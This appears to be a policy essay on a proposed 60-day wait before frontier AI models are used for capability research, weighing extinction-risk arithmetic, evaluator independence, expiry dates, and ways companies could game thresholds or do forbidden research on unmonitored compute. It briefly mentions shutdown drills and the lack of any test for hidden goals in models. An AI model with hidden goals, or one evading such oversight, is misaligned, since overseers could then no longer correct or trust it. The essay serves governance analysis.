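Suppose AI research would eventually prevent 6 million deaths a year. If the cures arrived 126 days late, about 2 million more people would die. Suppose also that a full year's delay would remove 10% of the risk of extinction, so that 126 days would remove about 3.5% of it. With 8 billion people alive, the rule would save more lives, on average, than would be lost to the delay if the chance of extinction is above about 0.7%.

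In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert's estimate was 3%, which is above that threshold, and the median superforecaster's was 0.38%, which is below it. On these assumptions, they should disagree about the rule. If the cures were delayed by only a quarter of the 126 days, because they also depend on laboratory work and trials, the threshold would fall to about 0.2% and both should support the rule. If a year's delay removed only 1% of the risk, the threshold would rise to about 7% and both should oppose it. This calculation leaves out future generations, which would strengthen the case for the rule, and rival states, which might weaken it.

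A four-month delay would use up all of a three-month lead over China, or between a third and two-thirds of a lead of 6 to 12 months. To protect the lead, Amodei would combine the domestic rule with tighter controls on chips, remote access to data centres, and the theft and copying of models. Lifland and colleagues add that a slower American frontier would also slow Chinese companies, because they would have weaker models to copy or steal. Nobody knows how much it would slow them, so Congress should make the agency report on the lead as well as on safety.

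The agency can set pass marks for the monitoring test and the shutdown drills due on day 45. There is no accepted test for hidden goals, so the company should submit whatever evidence it has. The agency should then clear the model only for work that people can check.

The rule looks worthwhile to someone who accepts the AI experts' estimate and believes that companies would use the time well. For someone who accepts the superforecasters' estimate, whether the rule is worthwhile depends on how long it would delay the cures.

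### Who sets the pace, and who watches

The political scientist Dave Karpf objects to letting AI companies design their own regulation. He argues that Amodei's September proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way. He accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it comes second to commercial ambition.

Amodei agrees with part of this. In November he wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single company that defects can endanger the public. It would also be odd for him to ask for a law that let the government block Anthropic's own training runs if he only wanted an advantage over competitors. But Karpf's objection still applies to the details, because a company that helps write the trigger can choose one that its rivals will reach first.

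Karpf is most persuasive about embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can punish the bank. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. He says Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and that evaluators who earn a fifth of that will eventually apply for one. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron.

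EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people from METR are working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists conditions for independence, including that evaluators should hold no shares in the company. The company has also brought in other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

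These are reasonable conditions, but Anthropic chose them and can change them. A law could deal with most of Karpf's objections by giving evaluators a right of access that the company can't withdraw. It could also pay them from a levy on all frontier companies, let the agency assign them to companies, and give the agency an unredacted copy of every report. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026), which applies lessons from bank regulation to AI, recommends a cooling-off period before officials can take jobs at the companies they regulated. The same period for evaluators would slow the revolving door but also make evaluators harder to recruit.

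### Whether the measures are too weak

Amodei believes a company can encourage the rest of the industry to copy its safety practices by setting an example, which he calls a race to the top. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's "top" is "still woefully inadequate", so the example is not worth setting if the company has to race toward superintelligence to do it.

The estimates of delay support a similar complaint about the waiting period. Gould and Bostock point out that four months is far less than the extra year or two Amodei wants. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years and international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate with China meanwhile.

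Stronger measures are available. In August, Lifland and colleagues suggested letting companies do AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. With a new generation every 120 days, researchers would be using models about two generations old. Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that capping capability research at 15% of computing power, starting in January 2027, would delay a runaway feedback loop by about a year.

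A government that isn't ready for such measures can still learn from a short wait. Lifland sees some value as practice even in Anthropic's 14 days. An agency that had enforced a 60-day wait several times would know how companies try to get around it, and could lengthen it if the evidence got worse.

But gradual tightening works only if there is time for it. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares waiting for a failed safety case to braking only near a cliff, where the brakes may work less well than the driver expected. He also expects companies to get dangerous models approved, because nobody knows what a convincing safety case for them would look like. The automatic wait partly addresses his objections, since it starts before anyone has judged a safety case, but the agency will still be under great pressure to say yes on day 60.

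### Gaming the threshold

Companies can avoid a threshold by improving their models in small steps. Suppose a model triggers a wait if it scores 10% higher than the company's previous model. Ten upgrades of 9% each would make the score about 2.4 times as high without triggering a wait. If each model is compared with the last one the agency cleared, the second upgrade triggers a wait.

Mehta describes how banks gamed similar rules. They had to hold capital in proportion to their risks, and some chose favourable assumptions for their own risk models. Under the latest international rules, a bank's own calculation can't bring its risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the figure from a standard formula. An AI regulator could likewise require each company to publish its score on a standard test next to its own estimate. Mehta would base most requirements on trends over several weeks or months, which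 are harder to manipulate than a single result, and add a few hard triggers for sudden jumps in dangerous capabilities.

A company could also break the rule in private. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nobody can enforce a delay on internal use without knowing how the company uses its computing power, because the company could do the forbidden research on machines that nobody monitors. He proposes regular reports that outside auditors verify. This seems right, so the reporting system has to exist before the waiting period can have much effect.

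The safety exemption will cause the most arguments. Research on making a model follow instructions more reliably, for instance, also makes it more useful. In a related proposal, Lifland and colleagues suggest requiring companies to publish nearly all the code and results of work they count as safety research. A company that must share its results with competitors has less reason to disguise capability research as safety work.

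Limits can also favour incumbents, so Mehta recommends stricter requirements for more capable companies. Whether the 60-day rule favours incumbents depends on its trigger. If a company has to wait whenever it improves on its own last model, a small company that is catching up waits as often as the leader. If a company has to wait only when its model advances the industry's frontier, as under Anthropic's policy, smaller companies can catch up during the leader's wait. That is better for competition, but a closer race may make every company less willing to be careful. Congress could exempt models well below the frontier and apply the wait to the few companies near it.

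### What should expire

People who dislike a temporary rule often fear it will become permanent, and an expiry date doesn't always prevent this. Congress set 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. But the federal ban on assault weapons ended on schedule in 2004 because Congress didn't renew it.

Mehta favours expiry dates that force the legislature to vote again, partly because a later government could use a safety agency for other purposes, such as spying on companies or punishing those it dislikes. He also thinks rules that relax when progress slows are more likely to survive changes of government than rules that only get stricter.

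A law can put the expiry date on the rule or on the company's permission to proceed, and this choice determines who has the burden of proof when that date arrives.

| | The rule expires | The permission expires |
|---|---|---|
| What ends | The government's power to make companies wait | The company's right to use a model for capability research |
| Who has to act | Whoever wants to keep the limit | The company |
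| If the evidence is inconclusive | Research continues without limits | Research with that model stops |
| Likely mistake | The limit disappears when it is most needed | Safe research stops because the agency is slow |

Renewing an American law takes a majority in both houses and the president's signature, or two-thirds of both houses without it. If the rule has an expiry date, a president could therefore end it by vetoing the renewal. Stanton quotes Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, who expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation that the new Congress passes. If he is right, the threat of a veto would make the rule hard both to pass and to renew.

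An expiry date on the permission has the opposite weakness, because an agency can stop research by not acting on applications. Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the US market by repeatedly asking for more evidence, but a bad reviewer could use the same power to block anything.

Congress could have each model's permission expire after six months and the rule itself after three years. At 140 days per generation, most companies would have a new model before the old permission ran out, so they would seldom have to renew one. Three years would span seven or eight generations, which is too long to go without a review, so the agency should publish one every year. The reporting duties should have no expiry date, because they impose little burden and Congress would need the information to decide whether to renew the rest of the rule.

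The annual review should record how many waits uncovered a fault that the company then fixed, how many days each wait delayed research, and whether the gap with China changed. Congress should be careful not to read too much into a year without serious faults. If 12 waits turned up none, the true rate could still be as high as about one in five. That might justify shortening the wait to 30 days, but it would be weak grounds for abolishing it, particularly if the next models were much more capable than those the agency had already seen.
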